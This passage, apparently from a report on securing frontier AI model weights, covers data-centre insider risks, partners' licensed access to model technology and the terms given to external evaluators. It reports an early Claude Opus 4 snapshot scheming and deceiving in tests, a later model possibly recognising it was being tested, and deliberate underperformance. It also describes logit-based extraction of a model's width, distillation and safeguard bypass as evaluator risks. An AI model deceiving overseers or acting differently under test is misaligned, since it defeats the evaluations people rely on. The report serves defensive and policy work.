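Intel told the researchers that a software update could not change the encryption in existing processors, so an update will not solve the problem. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a newer attack that also needs physical access and falls outside what the company promises to protect against. AMD nevertheless began releasing firmware fixes for it in December 2025.

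Since the hardware will stay vulnerable for some time, researchers have turned to proving where a machine is. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for the unique identifier of every processor it manages. A developer's key service would check this certificate along with the usual attestation. A forged report from a server in somebody's garage would fail because no trusted organisation would have signed a certificate for its processor. The extra check took about five milliseconds in tests on Intel hardware. Intel has its own version for its chips.

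However, Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, as technicians can. The certificates could still help with the repair chain. An operator can cancel a certificate without waiting for the chipmaker, so it could do this as soon as a fault ticket opens and restore the certificate only after inspecting the repaired machine. Until then, the server could not obtain the key to the weights, wherever it was taken.

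### Guarding the rack and the parts

Escorts are effective at keeping visitors away from racks they have no reason to touch. They are less effective against a field engineer working on the equipment he came to service, because a guard can't tell a necessary replacement from a suspicious one. Microsoft's digital escorts had the same problem with commands they did not understand.

A two-person rule requires an attacker to corrupt or deceive two people instead of one. It protects much less when both people work for the same small contractor and report to the same supervisor. It is also a burden at night, when a second technician has to leave their own tickets to be present for a drive replacement that one person could do in a few minutes.

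Locked cages keep other tenants' staff away from a developer's racks. They don't stop people who have a reason to be inside the cage, and the landlord often keeps a key for emergencies.

Numbered seals and sensors that record when somebody opens a case provide **tamper evidence**, but they reveal an intrusion only if someone checks them. Broken seals are normal in a hall with several repairs a day, so the useful alarm is one that flags a case opened without a matching repair ticket.

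**Encrypted drives** protect the weights regardless of who takes the drive or whether the paperwork is accurate. The key must be kept somewhere other than the server, or a thief who takes the whole machine gets both. Encryption does not help while the machine is running with the drive unlocked, and the case of Morgan Stanley's branches shows why it is important to check that encryption is turned on.

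Destroying drives on site prevents readable drives from leaving the building. The owner gives up their resale value. A shredder designed for hard disks may also leave the small memory chips of a solid-state drive intact. A member of the developer's or provider's own staff should check the serial numbers against the records before the drives are shredded, because a fake certificate can hide the fact that a drive never reached the shredder.

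**Parts tracking** can reveal a missing drive within hours, provided that the people who handle the parts cannot also edit the records. In March 2026, the Justice Department charged a former computer administrator at a federal defender's office with stealing equipment and falsifying an inventory record for a laptop he had pawned. He could add, remove and edit entries in the inventory system. The charges remain allegations. Software can check the inventory independently by comparing it with the serial numbers that installed components report.

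Drive encryption and on-site destruction are the best controls to start with, because they depend least on the technician's honesty. The other controls matter more against tampering, which encryption does not prevent.

Developers' published controls tend to deal with remote access. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists protections for model weights, including a second employee's approval for access, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, and refusal of requests from unapproved networks. These three controls are sensible, but they don't stop someone from physically removing a drive, because that requires no login or network request.

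### Building fast on shared sites

Operators often open the first halls of a new site while crews are still building the next ones. Construction brings in a large and changing workforce through layers of subcontractors, and the permanent fences, cameras and doors may not be ready. In July 2026, thieves allegedly took about $100,000 worth of copper wire from a data-centre construction site in Virginia (Oladimeji, 2026, *Three Men Arrested For Stealing Copper Wire From Virginia Data Center*). An unfinished hall contains no weights to steal, but a device hidden behind a wall or under a floor during construction could be very hard to find once the racks are in place.

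Developers are reluctant to lose the time it takes to check workers and inspect equipment, though they sometimes accept a delay for security. Anthropic postponed training a new base model while it strengthened its safeguards, according to the prospectus for its stock-market listing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). A developer has less say over a landlord's building schedule than over its own training schedule, particularly if other tenants are waiting to move in.

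On a shared site, several companies' technicians may use the same loading dock and corridors, and the landlord's guards decide who gets in. The landlord may also be a competitor. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites a filing by SpaceX, which has its own AI division, on an agreement to provide Anthropic with capacity in two data-centre clusters for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Nothing suggests that SpaceX has misused its position. But a site's owner normally controls the doors and cameras, so Anthropic would probably need contract terms that let it use its own locks, keep its own records and inspect the site.

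There appears to be no public record of a data-centre technician stealing model weights. The publicly known physical thefts involve hardware, mostly while it is being transported by road. *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes criminal groups that target these shipments. Cargo theft of all kinds had cost $725 million the year before. *Grand Theft Hardware As Thieves Steal $11.4M NVIDIA Chip Shipment* (Lilly, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the California authorities were investigating the hijacking of a single Nvidia shipment worth $11.4 million. New chips contain no weights, and their owners notice the theft at once, whereas nothing would be missing if someone copied a drive and put it back.

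## Strategic partners and their contractual rights to model technology

Some AI developers license their intellectual property (IP) to the companies that fund them, rent them computers or design chips with them. This IP can include model weights, code and unpublished methods. An engineer at a partner company may therefore receive a model's weights legally, whereas a technician who leaves a data centre with a copy has stolen them.

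A developer cannot simply keep such a partner out, since refusing to hand over something the licence covers may breach the contract. Instead, it has to limit what the partner receives, how many people can use it, on which machines, for what purpose and for how long. The developer also depends on the partner's security. Reaching RAND's SL3 gains it little if a partner keeps another copy of the weights at SL2. The Mistral leak was a small example of this, if Mistral's chief executive was right to blame a customer's employee.

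Microsoft, which has a licence to OpenAI's technology, employed 77,000 people in product research and development in June 2026, according to its annual report to US regulators, *Form 10-K* (2026). If 1% of them needed OpenAI's code, that would be 770 people whom OpenAI did not hire. The filing also describes an attack that began in late 2023, when hackers linked to a foreign state guessed the password of an old test account. They got into Microsoft's email and used what they found there to reach some of its source code. Microsoft does not mention any loss of OpenAI's technology, but a similar attack could expose a partner's code if Microsoft stored it the same way as its own.

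### What Microsoft may use

The clearest public accounts of Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology are two summaries that the companies issued in October 2025 and April 2026. The first came when OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation and Microsoft took a stake of roughly 27%. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft's rights to its models and products would run through 2032 and include models developed after artificial general intelligence (AGI), "with appropriate safety guardrails" that the summary does not define. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously described AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a person.

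A shorter right covers "research IP", which OpenAI defines as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". OpenAI gives the example of a model intended only for internal use or research. The right lasts through 2030 or until a panel of independent experts verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first.

Research IP excludes model architecture, weights, the code for running and fine-tuning models, and any IP related to data-centre hardware and software. Microsoft's rights to research IP may end early, but OpenAI says Microsoft keeps its rights to the excluded items, presumably through 2032. Together, these items are roughly what a thief would need to run a released model. In the summary, only OpenAI's consumer hardware is entirely outside Microsoft's rights.

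Models that OpenAI never intends to release are harder to classify, because such a model counts as research IP but model weights do not. It is unclear from the summary whether Microsoft may have the weights of an internal model, or whether any such right would end in 2030 or 2032. The answer could matter a great deal if OpenAI's internal models are more capable than those it sells.

Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune reports that this may have given OpenAI leverage to end or change Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. The panel that must now verify AGI removes some of that leverage, and so does the extension of Microsoft's model rights past AGI. Microsoft would still lose its research rights on verification, and with them access to OpenAI's new methods at about the time they became most valuable, though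 its engineers would remember the old ones.

### The 2026 amendment and the terms now in force

Microsoft and OpenAI announced an amended agreement on 27 April 2026, and both published the same list of its main changes (Microsoft, 2026). The table combines the April terms with the October terms that the companies did not mention again, on the assumption that these older terms still apply and that the panel has not verified AGI.

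| Subject | October 2025 | Terms in force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Licensed through 2032, exclusively until AGI | Licensed through 2032, non-exclusively |
| Research IP | Until verified AGI or through 2030 | Probably unchanged |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Allowed, with limits on computing power if it uses OpenAI's IP | Probably unchanged |
| Where OpenAI can sell | API products (which let other software use its models) only on Microsoft's Azure cloud until AGI | Any cloud, though products normally appear on Azure first |
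| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until verified AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's revenue share to OpenAI | Not described | Ended |

OpenAI's payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's business, reads this as the end of the AGI condition on the revenue share. The April announcement does not mention the separate condition on research IP.

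Microsoft and OpenAI appear to have amended their partnership only once in 2026, in April. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported in July that the companies had revised it "again", but the article describes the April terms.

The end of exclusivity matters for security because OpenAI can now license the same technology to other companies. Each new licensee that receives the weights would hold another copy and add its own staff to the people OpenAI has to trust. Amazon, which said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, is an obvious candidate, but OpenAI's products can be sold on Amazon's cloud without Amazon having a licence to the weights. Directions on Microsoft notes that Microsoft complained about the Amazon deal but did not go to court.

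### Anthropic's investors

Anthropic's partners have invested heavily, but none is publicly known to hold a licence as broad as Microsoft's. Amazon had invested $18 billion by October 2026, and Google had an option to buy $10 billion of shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic has in turn promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply Anthropic with computing power and resell its models (Rijo, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, 2026).

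Owning shares in a developer does not by itself give an investor a right to its technology. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock-market listing, describes a class of shares that are held mainly by "strategic business partners" and normally carry no vote. Investors with these shares benefit if Anthropic grows, but they have no claim on the weights unless another contract provides one.

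Anthropic published some of its contracts with its IPO filing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists five financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom, as well as an equipment lease. It covers terms such as interest rates, funding milestones and a 12% cap on Amazon's stake, but does not report a licence to model weights or research methods.

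This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that the financing agreements contain no such licence. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the contracts, including prices and revenue targets, under a rule that lets companies withhold confidential details that are not material to investors. A licence to Anthropic's main models would probably be material, so the rule should not allow Anthropic to hide one. But Rijo's list of exhibits does not include the cloud companies' ordinary service contracts, which would normally contain the terms on hosting, support access and copies of models.

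Partners can learn a lot about a developer without a licence to its technology. In a January 2025 report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, US Federal Trade Commission staff warned that such deals could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others cannot get. A company that resells a model at least knows how much customers use it, and one that supplies the computers can often tell when a large training run starts.

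### Apple, Google and joint chip design

Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that Apple would build its next foundation models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Their joint statement left out the terms, including whether Apple would receive Gemini's weights. If it does, Google has to trust Apple's engineers with them. If Google keeps the weights and runs the models for Apple, the main risk is to Apple's users, whose requests would pass through Google's machines. Apple's extension of Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud addresses that risk.

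To design a processor for a particular AI developer, a chip partner's engineers need to know the size of the calculations in the developer's models, the precision of the numbers they use and how much data the chips must exchange. Because a new chip takes about two or three years to develop, these figures can reveal what kind of model the developer expects to be training by then. The engineers seldom need the real weights, because a model of the same shape filled with random numbers runs at about the same speed. Real weights help in testing whether less precise numbers make the model's answers worse, but the developer can run that test itself and send back the results.

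Information about chips can also reach a third company. OpenAI has been designing its own accelerators with Broadcom, and Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's IP related to data-centre hardware. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in a November 2025 podcast interview that Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's chip and system designs. In April, Microsoft listed next-generation chips among its joint projects with OpenAI. Broadcom's engineers may therefore be helping to create designs that Microsoft can use, regardless of what Broadcom's own contract with Microsoft allows.

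### From a right on paper to a file on a server

Even when a company has a licence, its engineers need someone to send them the licensed material or open an account for them, and each method exposes different things.

| Route | What the partner's engineers can reach | Useful limit |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of code or weights | The version the developer sends | Send only what the product needs, and record who receives each copy |
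| Shared repository | Current code, its past versions and often engineers' comments | Give access to separate folders without the full history |
| Joint team | Meetings, plans and failed experiments | Keep a list of members and topics |
| Hosting by the partner | Possibly the weights, through the machines | Release the key only to approved software in an enclave |

A single delivery is the easiest way to share technology under control, because the developer can remove material first and knows what has left. Shared repositories are more convenient for engineers who fix faults every day, but an old version of a program may contain a method that the developer has since moved elsewhere. Joint teams are the hardest to limit, because someone who asks why a model runs slowly may need to hear about abandoned designs to understand the answer.

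Developers also share code with partners as part of ordinary engineering. Anthropic announced in November 2024 that its engineers were writing low-level programs for Amazon's Trainium chips and contributing to Amazon's software for the chips. Such a program performs one step of a model's calculation quickly, and its code can reveal details of the model's design, especially if the step is unusual.

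Microsoft is using its rights to OpenAI's technology to improve its own products. On an earnings call in April 2026, Microsoft told investors that it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to help evaluate products and lower its costs. One example was Researcher, a tool in its Copilot assistant that now adjusts how much it reasons based on the complexity of the request. Microsoft reported shorter delays and more accurate results. This work probably requires more access than an ordinary customer gets, though Microsoft did not say which code or weights its engineers used.

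Two earlier disputes suggest that the agreed procedures are not always followed. The *New York Times* reported in October 2024 that some OpenAI staff were upset because Microsoft engineers had downloaded important OpenAI software without following the protocols the companies had agreed. Microsoft may well have had a right to the software, but OpenAI could not keep an accurate record of copies if engineers bypassed the protocols. The same article described a Microsoft executive shouting at an OpenAI employee because he thought OpenAI was delivering new technology too slowly.

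The other dispute concerned an unreleased model. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with some users of its Bing search engine in India before the two companies' joint safety board had approved it. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it to the *New York Times* in 2024. Nobody stole anything, and the number of users was apparently small. But once a partner can run a pre-release model on its own service, the developer depends on the partner's managers to wait for approval.

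### When the partner is a competitor

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI once barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The October 2025 terms lifted that ban. By June 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) described Microsoft as free to compete directly with OpenAI. In November, Microsoft announced another group of its own models in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (Microsoft AI, 2026).

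Microsoft discloses the conflict of interest in its annual report, warning investors that many of the partners who supply its AI technology also compete with it. Malik reports that Microsoft is also making more use of models from OpenAI's rivals, including Anthropic. Microsoft therefore has commercial reasons to learn from OpenAI while reducing its dependence on the company.

Weights are worth more to a competitor than an ordinary account is, partly because of distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one. A customer normally sees only the words that the existing model chose. Someone with the weights can read the probability it gave to every possible next word. If the existing model gives word *v* probability *p(v)* and the new model gives it *q(v)*, training can adjust the new model to reduce

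−Σ *p(v)* log *q(v)*,

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Each position in a text then teaches the new model about thousands of alternatives instead of one word. A company with the weights can also do this as often as it likes without sending requests that the developer might notice.

The companies' summaries leave it unclear whether Microsoft may distil OpenAI's models in this way to build competing ones. Under the October terms, if Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to develop AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power until AGI was declared. Those limits were "significantly larger" than the systems used to train leading models at the time, so they may have restricted Microsoft little in 2025. Whether they restrict it more now depends on how much computing power it uses.

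Monitoring is weak against partner staff who use their access for a purpose the contract forbids. An engineer who reads OpenAI's code to make Copilot faster opens the same files as one looking for ideas for a Microsoft model, so the logs are identical. Separating the two teams, with different managers, accounts and storage, would work better, provided that the contract forbids using the code for Microsoft's own models.

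### When an engineer changes jobs

An engineer who works with OpenAI's code at Microsoft could move to a team building Microsoft's own models. Microsoft's personnel system would record a transfer, so the checks that normally follow a resignation might never start, and the engineer's old accounts could remain open for months. OpenAI may not hear about the move unless the contract requires Microsoft to report internal transfers as well as departures.

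If the engineer takes files to an outside rival, the breach is clearer. Methods the engineer remembers are harder to protect. Trade-secret law forbids using them, but the former employer or its partner would have to show that the rival did not work them out independently. Noncompete agreements help little in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, because courts there generally will not enforce them.

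Some technology contracts include a residuals clause, which lets each side's staff use general ideas that they remember without notes. This protects honest engineers who can't forget what they learned on a project. But it is a poor term for a developer whose best method can be explained in a short conversation, because the partner's staff could remember the method and use it. The public summaries of Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI do not mention such a clause, so it is unknown whether the agreement has one.

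According to Rijo, Anthropic employees lose a special class of voting stock if they join a competitor. This is a small deterrent, since the stock has no economic value, and it would not affect engineers at Amazon or Google, who would not have any. For partners' staff, a waiting period of several months before they join a competing project would probably be more effective, since some methods lose value quickly. The partner would have to keep a skilled engineer on less useful work during that time.

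A partner can also hire a developer's staff as well as license its models. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. Inflection agreed to this, so it was not an insider attack, but it shows how a partner can acquire nearly everything of value in a developer without buying the company, because the licence covers the model files and the new employees know how to use them.

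### When the agreement ends

A developer can close a partner's accounts in a day, but ending the partner's use of its technology takes longer. If Microsoft's licence expired after 2032, OpenAI would want Microsoft to delete the weights, including backups and copies on individual machines. Microsoft would have to move every product that still used them to another model. The public terms do not cover this changeover or specify whether Microsoft could keep running versions it had already received.

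Derived models make the problem worse, because deleting the original model would leave them in place. Microsoft, for example, may have fine-tuned an OpenAI model for a customer or used the model's answers to train a smaller one. The parties need to agree in the contract who owns derived models and whether they must also be deleted, preferably before any exist, because the partner may later have customers who depend on them.

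A developer can more easily enforce the end of a partner's access to a model if it never delivers readable weights. If the partner runs the model only in enclaves, the developer can withhold the decryption key after the last day, and the encrypted copies become useless when the machines restart. This does not restrict the partner's use of code or methods. It also lets the developer shut down the partner's products during a dispute, so a partner would be unwise to accept the arrangement without a notice period.

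Agreements may also end or be renegotiated early, which Microsoft warns can happen when an alliance fails to anticipate changing circumstances. Its terms with OpenAI changed twice in about six months, so the 2032 expiry date is not reliable. Partners should have access lists and deletion duties ready from the start, since they will be less inclined to cooperate if they part on bad terms.

### How broad the rights should be

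The best argument for giving a partner broad rights is that the partner can carry on if the developer fails. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. Microsoft had already built products on OpenAI's models, and its customers would have had good reason to care whether those products would keep working. Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, said at the time that Microsoft had the rights and the capability to continue if OpenAI disappeared.

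A developer can provide for continuity without giving thousands of people day-to-day access. It could place an encrypted copy of the weights and essential code with an independent custodian, who would release it only if the developer went bankrupt or stopped providing the service. Software companies have long used this arrangement, called escrow. Escrow for an AI model would need frequent updates and some way to test that the copy works, and the custodian would become another target.

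Partners also argue that they need access for security. A cloud company that understands the code can find flaws and respond faster to an attack, and it may have more security staff than the developer. This is a good reason to give a named team access to the software that runs on the partner's machines, but it hardly justifies sharing training methods, which a security engineer does not need to fix a server that is leaking data.

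The financial argument for a licence was probably stronger when Microsoft first invested. It put more than $13 billion into a research organisation that could have cut it off by declaring AGI, so a licence gave it some protection if OpenAI succeeded and then left. Microsoft now has other ways to profit. Its agreements with OpenAI brought in about $10 billion of revenue (not profit) in a single quarter, nearly 11% of its total revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion in October 2025.

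Anthropic's partners also earn money by selling its models. EconoTimes reports that cloud marketplaces provided 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. If the companies that run those marketplaces have no rights to Anthropic's research methods, that would show that investors will accept less than Microsoft obtained. However, they invested later than Microsoft did, when Anthropic had more bargaining power and they were less likely to lose everything.

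The argument against broad rights is that the developer and the public bear most of the risk, while the partner gets most of the benefit. More people and machines hold the secrets, and the developer cannot withdraw access over doubts about the partner's security unless the contract allows it. Giving the developer a right to suspend deliveries after a breach would be more useful than a general promise to keep material confidential. Partners should accept this, since they could keep running the versions they already have during the investigation.

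A partner's access to research methods should have the tightest limits. A partner can serve customers with only a finished model and the code to run it, and secure enclaves may eventually let it do so without seeing the weights. No similar technology can take back what an engineer learns from reading a training method.

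## What external evaluators and government testers are given, and on what terms

External evaluators want access to a model to find out what it can do and whether its safeguards hold. They want it for a shorter time and a narrower purpose than a partner company, which wants the developer's technology to build products. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. SecureBio tests for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Governments have testers too, notably the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. The UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026).

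### From agreement to report

Before a pre-release test, the evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement and an engagement letter that sets out the work. The evaluator and the developer also agree on rules of engagement, because an authorised attack on a model's safeguards can look exactly like a real one.

The developer then decides which version to share. The finished model often does not exist yet, so testers may get a checkpoint, a snapshot saved during training. In 2025 Apollo tested an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic trained the model further before release. Testing early leaves time for such changes, but the results may not apply to the released model.

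To measure the limits of a model's abilities, testers also need some safeguards turned off. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions may still be able to answer them, and the scores can make a refusal look like inability. Developers can supply a "helpful-only" version without the refusal training. They can also switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen prompts and answers. According to OpenAI's published safety report, SecureBio used a helpful-only version of GPT-5 in its 2025 tests wherever refusals would have blocked the measurement.

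Testers need different material to test the safeguards themselves. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK institute and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, with details of the design, known weaknesses and the scores they assigned. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the UK institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

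Most testers work through an API, so the weights stay on the developer's servers. Some can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Apollo and the UK institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in "a relatively short time" with only simple supporting software.

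A week is long enough to run existing tests but rarely long enough to design new ones or follow up an odd result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but Apollo was concerned that this might be because the model recognised that it was being tested. Testers need new experiments to find out whether that was the reason.

The evaluator normally reports to the developer before publishing. METR, for instance, obtained a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The statement revealed almost nothing confidential, though METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its GPT-5 report because METR had received sensitive information. None of METR's other published reports had needed such approval.

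Evaluators should keep some details private whatever the developer wants. UK AISI summarises an argument by its Canadian counterpart that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold, for example, test questions about chemical weapons and working techniques for bypassing safeguards.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

The EU Code requires "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. *Expanding External Access*, published in January 2026, proposes three access levels (AL) to fill the gap. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

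| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Prompts and answers, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | System prompt, dangerous topics in the training data, list and performance of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tuning (extra training) on the evaluator's data, word probabilities, classifier responses | Tool settings, how the developer ran its own tests | A large jump in capability |
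| AL3, white-box | Internal activations and gradients, custom training methods, full classifiers | Full internal reports, detailed contents of the training data, safety datasets | A release decision that depends on the result |

Evaluators get at least 20 business days under AL1 and AL2, and more under AL3. A one-week test therefore does not meet even AL1, however good the interface is.

The Code accepts three standards of appropriateness. The paper matches "best practice" to AL1, "the state of the art" to AL2 and "more innovative" processes to AL3. Regulators need not share this interpretation, which relies on public information about what developers have provided. In January the paper found no case of an external evaluator trying white-box methods on a closed model, but it called AL2 "clearly within reach" for leading developers.

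Grey-box access makes some results more precise. Suppose a test has 200 multiple-choice questions and the model has a 60% chance of answering each one correctly. If the evaluator asks each question once, the model's randomness alone gives the score a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. Reducing that to one point takes 12 runs. An evaluator who can read the probability of each answer gets the expected score in a single run. This works for short answers but helps much less with tasks that take an agent several hours.

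The same numbers can reveal the width of the model's network, a design detail that many developers keep secret. To choose its next word, a model multiplies a large matrix by a list of *d* internal numbers, where *d* is the network's width, and gets a score for every word in its vocabulary. The lists of scores vary in at most *d* independent directions, however many prompts an evaluator sends, so someone who collects more than *d* complete lists can work out *d*. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues demonstrated attacks of this kind on commercial models in 2024.

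### The RUSI taskforce's framework

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert's framework in May 2026. The framework draws on three workshops and individual consultations, which together involved 39 experts, including people from AI developers. It covers closed models and private evaluators but leaves out government regulators.

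Google supported the project behind *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, and it has an interest in how much outsiders may see of its models. The paper carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent Google's views. Its recommendations do not obviously favour developers. The first one on RUSI's page for the paper is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

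Hurel and colleagues define seven categories of risk:

- Model theft is copying the weights or training an imitation on the model's answers.
- Capability reconstruction is learning enough about the training methods and data to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation is changing the model itself, for instance by planting a back door.
- A jailbreak or safety bypass gets round the safeguards and leaves the model unchanged.
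- Accidental exposure is an unintended leak, through human error or weak protection.
- Credential compromise is an attacker's use of an evaluator's stolen login.
- Access persistence is the exploitation of access that stays open after the test.

They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of the other seven.

The paper's summary mentions six types of access, but its text mentions seven. The Access–Risk Matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data. The table gives all the matrix's ratings, with a dash where there is no rating.

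| Access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accident | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading model internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing model internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
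| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

"High" means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. The ratings rest on research, reported incidents and expert opinion, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They do not estimate how likely an evaluator is to attack or how much damage would follow, so a developer cannot add them up to get a total risk.

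Some of the blanks are hard to defend. The paper gives no rating for persistence where an evaluator can read model internals, although a forgotten account that can still read the weights would be very dangerous. It also gives none for stolen credentials in the row for tools and connections, although it describes that access as including authentication tokens.

Hurel and colleagues also borrow the labels AL1 to AL3 but define them differently. They place the raw chain of thought at AL2, while *Expanding External Access* includes chain of thought at AL1. A contract that promised only "AL1 access" could therefore lead to a dispute over whether chain of thought was included.

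The framework then proposes controls for each risk. The table shortens the list.

| Risk | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Enclaves, environments that block exports | Session logs, staff screening, storage rules | Intellectual-property terms, data destruction |
| Reconstruction | Compartments, interfaces limited to the task | Need-to-know approval, review of queries | Non-compete terms, no logging for distillation |
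| Jailbreak | Isolated fine-tuning | Coordinated disclosure, time limits | Responsible-disclosure agreement |
| Weaponisation | Access tiers by clearance or scope | Vetting of evaluators | Deadline for reporting dangerous capabilities, protection for good-faith research |
| Accident | Enclaves, data-loss prevention | Training, plans for unexpected discoveries | Incident notification |
| Credentials | Hardware keys, multi-factor login | Monitoring for unusual activity | Security assessment before access |
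| Persistence | Automatic expiry | Regular checks, offboarding | End dates, search for dormant accounts |

Model manipulation has no row of its own, even though the matrix rates it "High" for anyone who can change a model's internals, but isolated fine-tuning covers part of it. Developers are responsible for every technical control and share nearly all the others with evaluators. Hurel and colleagues assign no control to evaluators alone, which seems odd for tasks such as training an evaluator's own staff.

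### The same evaluator with two kinds of access

A six-person organisation might test whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen. It would start with black-box access to a helpful-only version for 20 business days.

The weights never leave the developer's servers. The evaluator could try to train an imitation on the model's answers, but this would take so many requests that the developer should notice. A stolen login is a more serious danger, because the thief could use an unreleased model that does not refuse dangerous requests. The transcripts are also hazardous if the model answers those requests well. Sensible controls include six separate accounts with hardware keys, a cap on requests, automatic expiry on the last day and encrypted storage for the transcripts.

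If the evaluator suspects that the model is doing badly on purpose, it might ask for white-box access to inspect the model's activations (the numbers that the network computes as it works) and fine-tune the model to bring out hidden knowledge. In RUSI's matrix, access to read the internals raises the rating for theft from "Medium" to "High" and for accidental exposure from "Low" to "High". If the evaluator can also change the internals, the matrix rates manipulation "High" as well.

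The developer can reduce these risks by running the evaluator's analysis code on its own machines and releasing only approved results. Fine-tuning takes place on a separate copy of the model that the developer deletes afterwards, so a planted back door would not reach customers. If the work requires direct access to files, the evaluator can do it on the developer's premises. The controls on logins and transcripts stay in place.

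This arrangement is slower, because someone at the developer has to inspect what leaves. It also reveals the evaluator's methods to the developer. An enclave could protect both sides' secrets, but *Expanding External Access* notes that current systems need all parties online at the same time and handle very large calculations poorly.

### Confidentiality, retention and secure rooms

A non-disclosure agreement lets a developer sue an evaluator who reveals its secrets, but it works best when the developer also limits what each person sees. A badly drafted agreement could stop an evaluator from warning anyone about a dangerous model. The contract should say whom the evaluator may tell, such as a government institute, if the developer does not act.

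The developer wants the evaluator to delete transcripts and confidential documents after a fixed period. The evaluator has reason to ask the developer not to keep the test questions, since a model trained on them will do well on the next test without being any safer. Both need to keep enough records to settle a dispute about the results, perhaps in an encrypted archive that neither can open alone.

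Secure rooms work well for documents that should never leave the building, such as a full internal test report. The evaluator reads them on the developer's computer, with an escort and without a personal phone or laptop. Other industries have long used such rooms for auditors, but they are inconvenient for an evaluator in another country and almost useless for tests that run for days.

A named-user list limits access to specific people and rules out shared logins. This may frustrate small evaluators when someone falls ill during a one-week test, so the contract should name one or two substitutes in advance.

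AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the conditions an evaluator needs to do credible work. According to *Expanding External Access*, AEF-1 sets "minimum operating conditions", including enough technical access to assess whatever the test is about. It recommends sharing system prompts, training information, internal test results and known weaknesses where relevant. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to as well. Using a standard should save both sides some negotiation, but how much access is "enough" remains a matter of judgement, and no law requires developers to follow AEF-1.

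### Leaks against shallow tests

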